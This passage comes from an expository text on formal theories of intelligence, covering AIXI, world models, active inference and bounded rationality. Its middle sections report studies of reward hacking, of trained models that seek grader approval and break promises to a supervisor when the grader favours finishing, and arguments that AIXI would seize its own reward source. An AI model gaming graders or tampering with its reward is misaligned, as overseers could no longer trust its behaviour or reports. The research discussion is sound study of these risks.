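Legg and Hutter use reward because a tester has to let the agent know its goal. A tester can't explain a goal in words even to a dog, but a reward signal works with any agent that can learn from it. In their Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess.

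A single game can't measure generality. If someone changed the rules of chess, Legg and Hutter remark, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They therefore add up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the agent's universal intelligence, π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The environments can't all have the same weight because there are infinitely many of them and the sum would be infinite.

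The measure also has to compare rewards at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 steps, the second leads 936 to 900. A common solution is to discount future rewards at a fixed rate, but this limits how far ahead the agent looks. At 5% per step, it hardly plans beyond 20 steps. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by including only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

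A toy version of the calculation needs only two environments, each a game with two buttons. Each game offers rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in turn, which add up to 1. The player collects a reward only by pressing the left button in game A, and only by pressing the right in game B. Missed rewards are lost. One agent always presses left, so it earns 1 in game A and 0 in game B. The other, a learner, tries right first and switches to left for good if it gets no reward. It earns 1/2 in game A, because it misses the first reward, and 1 in game B.

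If each game takes 3 bits to describe, both have a weight of 1/8. The left-presser scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.125. The learner scores 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.188, which is higher, as it should be.

### The AIXI equation

Hutter's AIXI, the ideal agent of universal artificial intelligence, chooses each action according to the following equation:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

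Here aₖ is the action it takes at step k. The equation is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) weighs one possible future. It adds up the weights of all the programs q that reproduce AIXI's experience so far and then produce that future, given the actions that AIXI takes. The weights depend on each program's length, ℓ(q), as in Solomonoff induction.
- (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward in that future, from the current step k to the last step AIXI considers, m.
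- Each Σ to the left of that adds up the results for everything AIXI might observe at one step.
- Each "max" picks the best action at a later step, after AIXI has seen what happened before it.
- "arg max" selects the current action that leads to the highest value overall.

Suppose AIXI is about to play one of the two button games, and only two programs fit its experience. Game A takes 3 bits and game B now takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. If AIXI tries the left button first and switches if necessary, the value is 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 1/2 = 0.141. If it tries the right button first, the value is 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1 = 0.094. It therefore presses left, and learns from the result which game it is playing.

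No agent can beat AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, because AIXI maximises the same weighted sum that the measure calculates. AIXI also explains Romeo's behaviour very directly. If a wall blocks one route to reward, the programs that fit its experience will predict that, and another action will come out on top. (Programmers have built rough approximations of AIXI that computers can run.)

### Objections to the ideal agent

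Like Solomonoff induction, the measure and AIXI both depend on the language in which the programs are written. Game B took 3 bits in the first calculation and 5 in the second. With 5 bits, the learner's score falls to 0.094, below the left-presser's 0.125, so an agent that never learns counts as more intelligent. The problem remains in the complete measure, which includes infinitely many other environments. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer could run scores close to the maximum under some choice of language.

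The choice of language matters more for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. Solomonoff's learner can start with a bad language and recover, because it keeps receiving data whatever it expects, but AIXI has to act to get its data. Leike and Hutter describe a language in which the shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from a certain routine ends all future reward. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never finds out that the prediction was false. Nobody has found an agreed way to define a "natural" language that would exclude such oddities.

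Another objection is that AIXI is separate from its environment. The two exchange signals, but nothing in the environment can change how AIXI thinks. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI itself. A robot that reasoned this way might consider dropping an anvil on its own head. It could predict that the rewards would stop, if its experience suggested that, but it would still expect to be there choosing its next action. Real agents are made of the same material as their surroundings, and people learn early that a blow to the head affects thinking.

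A third difficulty is that AIXI would seize control of whatever produces its reward if it could, because its equation refers only to the numbers it receives. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered several kinds of ideal agent that could alter their own inputs, and argued that a reward maximiser would choose to. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found similar behaviour in rats, which would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains. Many people, though, say they would refuse to be connected to a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions. They want their children to be well, and merely believing it isn't enough. An agent could have a goal of that kind if it valued states of the world and treated reward only as evidence about them. But its designer would then have to specify those states, which the reward signal was meant to avoid.

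### What trained models come to want

Neural networks don't have AIXI's equation built in. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the resulting model may never represent the score. In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles, so it had kept its skills, but it used them to pursue a goal the researchers hadn't intended.

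In training, wanting the coin and wanting to go right produced the same behaviour, so Dennett's test could not have separated them. It can be similarly hard to tell whether a model is trying to do a task well or to please the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A model is reward-seeking if it reasons about what the grader will reward and acts on that reasoning. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. An agent that spins a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, even if it doesn't know that a reward exists. A model that refrains from cheating only because a grader would catch it is reward-seeking, even though it does what its designers want.

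Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for hidden goals, found a way to separate the two motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then did a task they could finish only by breaking their word to a supervisor. If a model is motivated by what the grader rewards, the copies should behave differently. The researchers used documents because the model might have disbelieved the same information in its instructions or recognised a test.

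They applied the method to versions of o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

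The difference matters more than the rates. On the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and company leaders, training had little effect. So the model seems to have become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to whatever the documents said.

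*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, pseudonymous, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, including its training, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

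One explanation is that reward-seeking works on almost every kind of task. Suppose that each success makes the habit behind it 1% more likely relative to the alternatives, and that a model has 1,000 successes spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind is boosted at most 10 times, which makes it about 1.1 times as likely. The habit of working out what the grader rewards could be boosted all 1,000 times, which would make it about 21,000 times as likely. This exaggerates the advantage, because a habit is boosted only when the model uses it. But a general habit could still overtake specialised ones that started out far more common.

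*Physics of RL* makes this argument with a toy mathematical model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) provides a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

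A model could also seek reward as a means to something else, for example to prevent developers from changing a goal it already has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might remove this motive. The model would need an extra reasoning step to check whether pleasing the grader still serves its real goal. During training the answer is always yes, so the step doesn't change the model's behavior and might disappear. This is speculative, and the o3 experiment can't test it because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means would both follow the grader while it is watching.

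Varied training might also spread traits that developers want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training, and the gains lasted when testers tried to undo them. This is encouraging, but a skilled reward-seeker would also do well on benchmarks, since every benchmark has a grader. Changing what the improved models believe about graders would better test why they behave well.

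### The goal trained for and the goal acquired

In each of these cases, the goal that training rewards differs from the goal the system ends up with. Evolution likewise selected for descendants but produced people who want company and good food. A theory has to represent both goals to explain how they come to differ.

Universal artificial intelligence can't do this, because AIXI has no goal except the reward in its equation. An agent that ran past the coin would get a lower score on Legg and Hutter's measure, which doesn't record what it was trying to do instead. Reward maximisation also leaves this out, and treats the runner as a learner that needs more varied levels. Those would probably have fixed the runner's mistake, but more varied training is a poor remedy for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks in every environment. Chollet's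 account takes the task and its scoring as given, so it doesn't address what goal a system pursues.

Active inference represents an agent's goals as preferences built into its model of the world. These preferences need not match what a trainer rewarded, and the theory leaves the modeller to specify them. Soar stores its current goal explicitly, so a researcher can read it and compare it with the goal the programmer intended, but the programmer usually supplied the top-level goal.

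Wang's theory gives a reason to expect derived goals to diverge from the original ones. NARS derives new goals from the ones it receives and then treats them as independent, because it lacks the time to keep checking each one against its source. It can therefore keep pursuing a derived goal that no longer serves the original. People do this too, as when someone saves for decades to enjoy retirement and then can't bear to spend the money.

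Prediction at scale best accommodates the difference between the training objective and the goals a network learns, since researchers can study the objective and the trained network separately. It doesn't yet specify which goal will emerge. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the objective doesn't favor either, so the outcome depends on which one the network is more likely to form first and how widely each applies. Apollo Research's framework is a first step toward measuring the effect of how widely a goal applies. Predicting which goals a network will form is harder, because it requires knowing what concepts the network already has.

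## Predicting, planning and exploring

An agent with a goal has to choose actions that will achieve it. It can repeat whatever worked before, or it can predict the results of several actions and pick the best. Prediction lets people avoid walking off a cliff without having to fall first. It requires a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described thought as running an internal model of reality before acting. The model can leave out most of the world and still be useful, as a metro map is for planning a journey because it shows how stations connect, even though its distances are wrong.

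### What a world model adds

Many psychologists of the early twentieth century explained behaviour as links between stimulus and response, strengthened by reward. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this by running hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day. One group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer errors. Another never found any and improved only a little. A third group found nothing for ten days and then found food on the eleventh. The next day, its errors fell to about the level of the group that had always been fed. These rats had apparently learned the layout before they had a reason to use it, which Tolman called latent learning.

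A grid with two rows and three columns illustrates the difference. A robot starts in the middle of the bottom row. It moves left or right, then up to the corner above, and can't turn back. The top left corner holds 10 pieces of food and the top right corner holds 4. A model-free robot stores one number for each move, 10 for both moves on the left and 4 for both on the right. A model-based robot stores a map of where each move leads and how much food is in each corner. Both robots go left, where there is more food.

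Now someone empties the left-hand corner, puts each robot on the square below that corner, and lets it move up. The model-free robot lowers its value for that move to 0. Its value for going left from the start is still 10, because it hasn't made that move since, so it goes left again next time. The model-based robot changes one entry on its map, works out that left now leads to nothing, and goes right.

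In Tolman and Honzik's maze, a model-free learner that passed value back by one choice per run would need about 14 runs with food, but the rats needed only one. A learner that credited every choice in a run would learn faster, but it would also credit the wrong turns.

Model-free choice is still useful because looking up a number is faster than planning. Animals seem to use both methods. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food usually press it less after the food has made them ill, but rats trained for a very long time often keep pressing.

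### The good regulator theorem

Tolman's rats seem to have had a model of the maze, but other capable agents might manage without one. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that they can't. In their setup, a regulator's action and the state of the rest of the system together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcome as constant as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

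H = −Σ p(z) ln p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. H is 0 if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that, among the regulators that make the entropy H as low as possible, the simplest always takes the same action in the same state.

Suppose a heating controller sometimes leaves the house warm in cold weather and sometimes chilly. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever is more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal controller must produce only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random doesn't lower the entropy further, and the simplest controller always uses the same one in that state.

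Conant and Ashby call such a controller a model of the weather because its actions are a function of the weather. They conclude that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The proof doesn't support this, since a controller that did the same thing whatever the weather would also count as a model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof lets the controller see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal controllers are not models, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, since a house that is always freezing has an entropy of zero.

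The stronger reading is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) says the theorem establishes that every good regulator must contain a model, and counts a thermostat as an example. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that such a permissive definition of a model covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem is no evidence that models are necessary.

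Two later results are more careful. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This applies even to a doorstop, but the interpretation is trivial because the doorstop's "beliefs" never change.

Wentworth instead looks for conditions that force a regulator to store a model. His regulator receives some information now and more later, has to keep its memory as small as possible, and learns which of many tasks it faces only from the later information. To perform optimally, it has to remember how probable each state of the system is, since any of those probabilities might matter for the task it turns out to face. The argument relies on the regulator having to handle a variety of tasks, an ability that also distinguishes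 a general agent from a thermostat.

### What general agents must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn variety into a theorem about the agent's knowledge of its environment. They assume the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change.
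- The agent sees the current state, has at least two possible actions, and doesn't choose at random.
- It accepts any goal made up of at most n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences.
- Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This is the regret bound, and δ is the largest shortfall it allows.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

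√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. An observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways, by having the door open at most r times in ten pushes or by having it open more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these. If r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent chooses that. If r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. The observer can infer from the switch that the door opens about seven times in ten.

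For this door, an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with a δ of 0.1 must encode the probability to within 7 percentage points. With a δ of 0.5, the limit rises to 9 points. The guarantee disappears for goals of one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need a model, since it can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely that action is to work.

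They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound, but the average error in the extracted model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. A table listing the right move for every goal would satisfy it without any planning. The test goals also resemble bets on probabilities, so assuming that an agent is good at them comes close to assuming that it knows those probabilities. The result is therefore compatible with training an agent by model-free methods, but it implies that the agent will have learned a model if the training works well enough.

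*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, if δ is below 0.5. But this version defines goals in terms of hidden states, so an agent could achieve a goal without knowing that it had. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also suspects that the result could fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

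An agent needs to know more to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals. If it knows that the barometer falls when a storm is coming, it can plan well without knowing whether one causes the other. But if someone tampers with the barometer, the agent needs to know whether the barometer affects the storm. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

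### World models inside language models

Whether language models have world models depends partly on the definition. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhihui Zhu (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to very different things, including simulators and systems that generate observations and actions together. In a weak sense, a network has a world model if it represents the current state of something, and there is good evidence that networks do this. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies showing that networks trained on sequences of moves or text represent the positions of pieces in a board game and the coordinates of places. It also cites failures to track changes over several steps.

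In a harder test, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in new solar systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics, but its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between samples of solar systems. Predicting the next move in the board game Othello doesn't require telling apart two arrangements of pieces that allow the same next moves, and similar networks trained on the game tended to treat such arrangements alike.

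The planetary failure can be fixed. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a transformer given a long record of past positions learns the geometry of the whole orbit, as Johannes Kepler did. Given only a few recent positions and some built-in preference for smoothness, it learns a force law like Newton's. Training a network to predict can therefore produce either model, depending on the network's input and which patterns are easiest for it to learn.

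Results with actual language models are also mixed. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) tested them on pulley systems. The models seemed to register whether an arrangement was jumbled but didn't reason about it explicitly, and the paper attributes much of their success to rough rules of thumb. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models to predict what actions do in text-based environments. The trained models kept a consistent state over long sequences and helped other agents act more safely, although this depended on how much of the relevant behaviour their training covered.

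Those experiments used models that are now old. GPT-6 Astra probably needed some model of each game to plan its moves in ARC-AGI-3. Astra's written notes may have held part of that model, so this is better evidence that the whole system had a model of the game than that the network alone did.

### Active inference

Active inference makes the world model central to everything an agent does. The agent's model gives a probability p(o, s) to each combination of an observation o and a hidden state of the world s. The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), but calculating it exactly would mean adding up every hidden state that could have produced o. The agent instead holds an approximate belief q(s) and reduces a quantity called variational free energy:

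F = Σ q(s) × (ln q(s) − ln p(o, s))

F equals the surprise plus the divergence between q(s) and the belief Bayes' rule would give. The divergence is never negative, so F is never below the surprise.

Suppose someone in a windowless room hears tapping on the roof. Rain and dry weather were equally likely beforehand, and the chance of tapping is 80% in rain and 20% in dry weather. If the person's belief stays at 50:50, F is 0.92. Raising the belief in rain to 80%, as Bayes' rule requires, lowers F to its minimum of 0.69, which equals the surprise of the tapping. To encounter less surprise in future, the person has to act to get different observations.

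Future observations haven't happened yet, so the agent compares actions by their expected free energy, G:

G = −(expected value of preferred outcomes) − (expected information gain)

The value of an outcome is ln p*(o), where p* represents the agent's preferences by giving higher probabilities to outcomes it wants. The information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. The agent either picks the action with the lowest G or gives that action the highest probability.

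A diner is choosing between two cafés. The diner knows that the familiar one serves a good meal 70% of the time. The new one is equally likely to be always good or always bad. The diner's preferences are 0.8 for a good meal and 0.2 for a bad one.

| | Familiar café | New café |
|---|---|---|
| Value of preferred outcomes | 0.7 ln 0.8 + 0.3 ln 0.2 = −0.64 | 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.92 |
| Information gain | 0 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
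| G | 0.64 | 0.22 |

The diner tries the new café and then has nothing left to learn, so the diner will return if the meal was good and go back to the familiar café if it was bad. With stronger preferences, 0.99 for a good meal and 0.01 for a bad one, G would be 1.39 for the familiar café and 1.61 for the new one, and the diner would choose the familiar café.

### Objections to active inference

Critics often complain that nothing could refute the theory, because for almost any behaviour, a modeller can find preferences that make it minimise expected free energy. Friston accepts that the general principle can't be refuted. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is used to derive theories and isn't itself testable. But specific models based on it can be tested. In 2023 Takuya Isomura and colleagues used one to predict how connections between cultured rat neurons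 would change as the neurons learned to separate mixed signals. This is a fair defence, but one model's success only weakly supports the principle, because the model's failure would not have refuted it.

Another objection is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the agent's model. A creature that expects to eat and meet others would find the room more and more surprising. This solves the problem by calling hunger an expectation, so the explanation then depends entirely on where the expectations came from.

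Expected free energy provides a second reply, because it favors actions that yield information and a dark room offers none. But Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley showed in 2021 that expected free energy is not simply variational free energy extended to the future. The extension they consider natural discourages exploration. Curiosity is therefore an additional assumption, not a consequence of avoiding surprise.

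Active inference also has few results at scale. Most of its models deal with small mazes and simple choices, and no active inference system can handle close to the range of tasks that a large language model can. AXIOM, a 2025 active inference program, learned simple video games from 10,000 steps of play each. This is evidence of efficient learning, but the program started with built-in assumptions about objects that suited those games.

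### Curiosity and the noisy television

A reward maximiser can also explore, but only to gain more reward. If the diner has ten meals left, always eating at the familiar café yields seven good meals on average. Trying the new café first yields 8.15, because the diner can keep eating there if it is good and switch back if it isn't. AIXI makes the same kind of calculation. On the diner's last night in town, however, a reward maximiser would choose the familiar café, while the active inference agent would still give up expected reward for information it could never use.

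Curiosity often leads animals to explore even when it brings no immediate benefit. Tolman's rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food in it. An animal usually can't work out in advance what a piece of knowledge will be worth, so evolution may have made finding things out rewarding in itself.

AI researchers have tried to do the same by adding a reward for curiosity. The simplest versions reward an agent for reaching new situations or for making prediction errors. Both fail if the environment contains a television showing random static. Every picture is new and unpredictable, so the agent can collect rewards forever by watching. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave agents an action that changed the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction errors then learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

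Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a solution in 1991, which was to reward the agent for improving its predictions. An agent can't get better at predicting static, so it earns nothing for watching it, and it earns nothing for what it has already mastered. Infants seem to have similar preferences. Celeste Kidd and colleagues found in 2012 that seven- and eight-month-olds look away sooner from events that are very predictable or very surprising. The weakness of rewarding improvement is that an agent may make no progress on a difficult subject at first, and so may give up too early.

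Active inference also avoids the television if the agent knows the static is random, since random static provides no information about anything else. If the agent suspects a pattern, it will watch until the evidence convinces it otherwise. Active inference differs from rewards for progress mainly because the agent estimates what it would learn from an action before taking it, while rewards for progress depend on learning that has already happened. This lets the agent plan experiments, but the estimate requires explicit probabilities for everything the agent might discover, which are hard to compute for a large network.

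Prediction at scale doesn't explain curiosity, because in pretraining a network has no control over what it reads next. Developers have to add exploration. *WorldLLM* (2025) adds it by having an agent search for events that a language model predicts badly, and revising the model's written theories of the environment to fit them. Chollet's measure would favour an agent that chose informative experiences, since it would need fewer of them, but doesn't explain how to choose them.

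### Defining intelligence by prediction

Prediction is so useful that some researchers equate it with intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, thinks this is nearly right, but points out that a weather-forecasting system predicts well without being intelligent, and that two people can both foresee rain when only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

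Chen divides prediction into two kinds. Reactive prediction is a quick response to an event, such as jumping out of the way of a truck. Spontaneous prediction needs no trigger and includes planning and forming hypotheses. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability", which involves thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. By this account, if two people foresee a large olive harvest, the one who reserves all the presses and rents them out is more intelligent than the one who waits for cheaper oil. The benefit can go to someone else, such as the person's family.

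To test this, Chen suggests simulated worlds in which people and machines get the same information. A laundry robot, for example, would predict when to hang clothes out and when to bring them in. Testers would score the predictions and then check how wet the clothes were.

The definition has an advantage over defining intelligence as prediction alone, because it explains why knowledge has to affect what an agent does. But it doesn't specify how to combine accuracy and benefit, so it can't rank an excellent forecaster who gains little against a mediocre one who gains a lot. Gains also depend on more than intelligence, since only someone with money can reserve the presses. Chen also allows that a poor predictor with many ideas for action could be highly intelligent, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires benefiting from accurate predictions.

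Chen concludes that current AI agents aren't intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. Astra's exploration and planning in ARC-AGI-3 show that the claim about spontaneous prediction is out of date. It is less clear whether a model gains from its predictions. Its users certainly do, but Chen requires that the agent itself value the result, and there is still little evidence about what trained models value.

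The theorem by Richens and colleagues also suggests that the two halves of the definition are connected. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must encode accurate predictions, so a sufficiently broad test of what it can gain would also test prediction. A test of prediction alone wouldn't measure what an agent can gain, because a perfect forecaster might never act on its forecasts.

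## Thinking with limited time, memory and computation

Planning takes time, and the world keeps changing while an agent plans. A chess grandmaster may play the first ten moves from memory in a minute, think for half an hour about the eleventh, and then choose a move without being certain that it is the best. The grandmaster can't be certain because, as Herbert Simon pointed out, finding the perfect move by exact calculation would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Like the grandmaster, every physical agent has to find a good enough action in the time available and judge which decisions deserve more thought.

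### What an ideal agent would cost

AIXI, the ideal agent, has neither problem because its equation ignores the cost of thinking. No computer can run it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter notes that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's choice, but nobody could be sure that they had settled yet. He therefore describes a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits and lets each run for at most t operations per step:

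1. Before its first action, it goes through every possible proof of a certain length and keeps the programs that it can prove never overestimate their future reward.
2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs. Each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. If a program runs out of time, its estimate counts as zero.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

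The proofs prevent a useless program from being selected just because it outputs an enormous estimate. AIXItl's choices are at least as well justified as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. A program that makes good choices but can't justify them with a high estimate may still do better.

The running time is on the order of t × 2ˡ per step. Suppose l is 100 bits, enough to store a 12-letter word, and each program runs for a millionth of a second. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such programs, so a single step would take 40 million billion years, or about three million times the age of the universe. The search for proofs would take even longer, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

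AIXItl also doesn't decide how much to think. Someone has to fix t and l in advance, so every decision gets the same budget, whether the agent is choosing a meal or escaping a fire.

### Deciding when to stop

In the 1950s Simon proposed replacing perfect rationality with bounded rationality, which means choosing sensibly with the information and computing capacity an agent has. His best-known example is satisficing, in which the agent considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level, the least it would be content with, rather than comparing them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a case from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows why the standard theory needs changing. The theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

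Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, make the cost explicit. In their view, the best procedure for making a decision is the one with the highest value of:

expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

Thinking about one decision also takes time that is then unavailable for the next. The idea of weighing further computation against acting on a partial result appeared earlier in AI, where Eric Horvitz proposed it in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). A simple version applies a fixed penalty to each mental step, and *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) uses it for planning.

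Suppose someone is trying to think of a birthday present. Each idea takes time worth 2 points, and its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the best idea so far is worth a, the next one has a (100 − a)/100 chance of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (100 − a)/2. The expected gain from one more idea is therefore:

(100 − a)² / 200

Continuing is worthwhile when a is 70, where the gain is 4.5, but not when a is 90, where the gain is 0.5. At 80, the gain equals the 2 points of time that another idea takes, so the best policy is to accept the first idea worth at least 80. This takes five ideas on average, and the chosen one is worth about 90, which leaves 80 after subtracting 10 points for time. Someone who compared 50 ideas would find one worth about 98 but use 100 points of time. If time were scarcer and each idea took 8 points, the threshold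 would fall to 60.

Satisficing is therefore the optimal policy here once we count the effort of thinking, and the amount of effort determines the aspiration level. The same reasoning can explain behaviour that looks irrational. When one option wins 70% of the time and another wins the other 30%, people often choose the first only about 70% of the time, although always choosing it would win more. Edward Vul and colleagues suggested in 2014 that people imagine one outcome and act on it. Doing so wins 58% of the time. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority takes three times as much thought and wins only 61% of the time. Consistent with this, people choose the better option more often when more money is at stake.

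In one set of planning experiments that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time. In simple perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most dots in a group are moving, people tend to gather more evidence than the best trade-off requires.

Deciding carefully how long to think takes more thinking, and deciding how long to spend on that decision takes more still, which creates a regress. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely have to weigh the benefit of more thinking against the time it takes, because they already have rules, from evolution and learning, that roughly balance the two. These rules stop the regress for familiar decisions, but in an unfamiliar one the agent has to guess which rule applies.

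The theory is also flexible, because when people don't behave as a model predicts, researchers can revise the assumed costs or the list of available mental steps and try again. Lieder and Griffiths recommend doing this, and describe their approach as a method for building models, not a complete theory of the mind. The approach is informative only when researchers can measure the costs separately, or when the same costs predict behaviour in a new task.

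### The cycle of thought in ACT-R and Soar

Resource rationality specifies which procedure would be best, but not what carries it out. In the cognitive architectures ACT-R and Soar, thought is a series of short cycles. Working memory holds the current situation and goals, and procedural memory holds rules about what to do. On each cycle, the architecture selects one action that fits the contents of working memory and performs it. The action may be external, such as pressing a key, or internal, such as looking up a fact in long-term memory. Either way, it changes working memory, and the next cycle starts from the new contents.

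Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, puts one cycle of either architecture at about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour. Neither ACT-R nor Soar has a separate module for planning, so a plan takes many cycles. Perception keeps updating working memory during those cycles, so an agent with suitable rules can drop its plan when something urgent happens.

Soar's cycle has five phases, which *CogRec* (2025) lists as input, propose, select, apply and output. If the agent's rules don't determine what to do, the result is an impasse. Suppose a robot has to take a loaded trolley upstairs:

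1. The robot's rules propose both the stairs and the lift, and no rule favours either. This is a tie, one of several types of impasse.
2. Soar creates a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to break the tie. There the robot simulates both options and finds that the trolley would get stuck on the stairs.
3. The result is a preference for the lift. This breaks the tie, so Soar deletes the substate and the robot takes the lift.
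4. Soar traces which facts led to the result and turns them into a new rule: when choosing between stairs and a lift with a trolley, prefer the lift. Soar's developers call this chunking.

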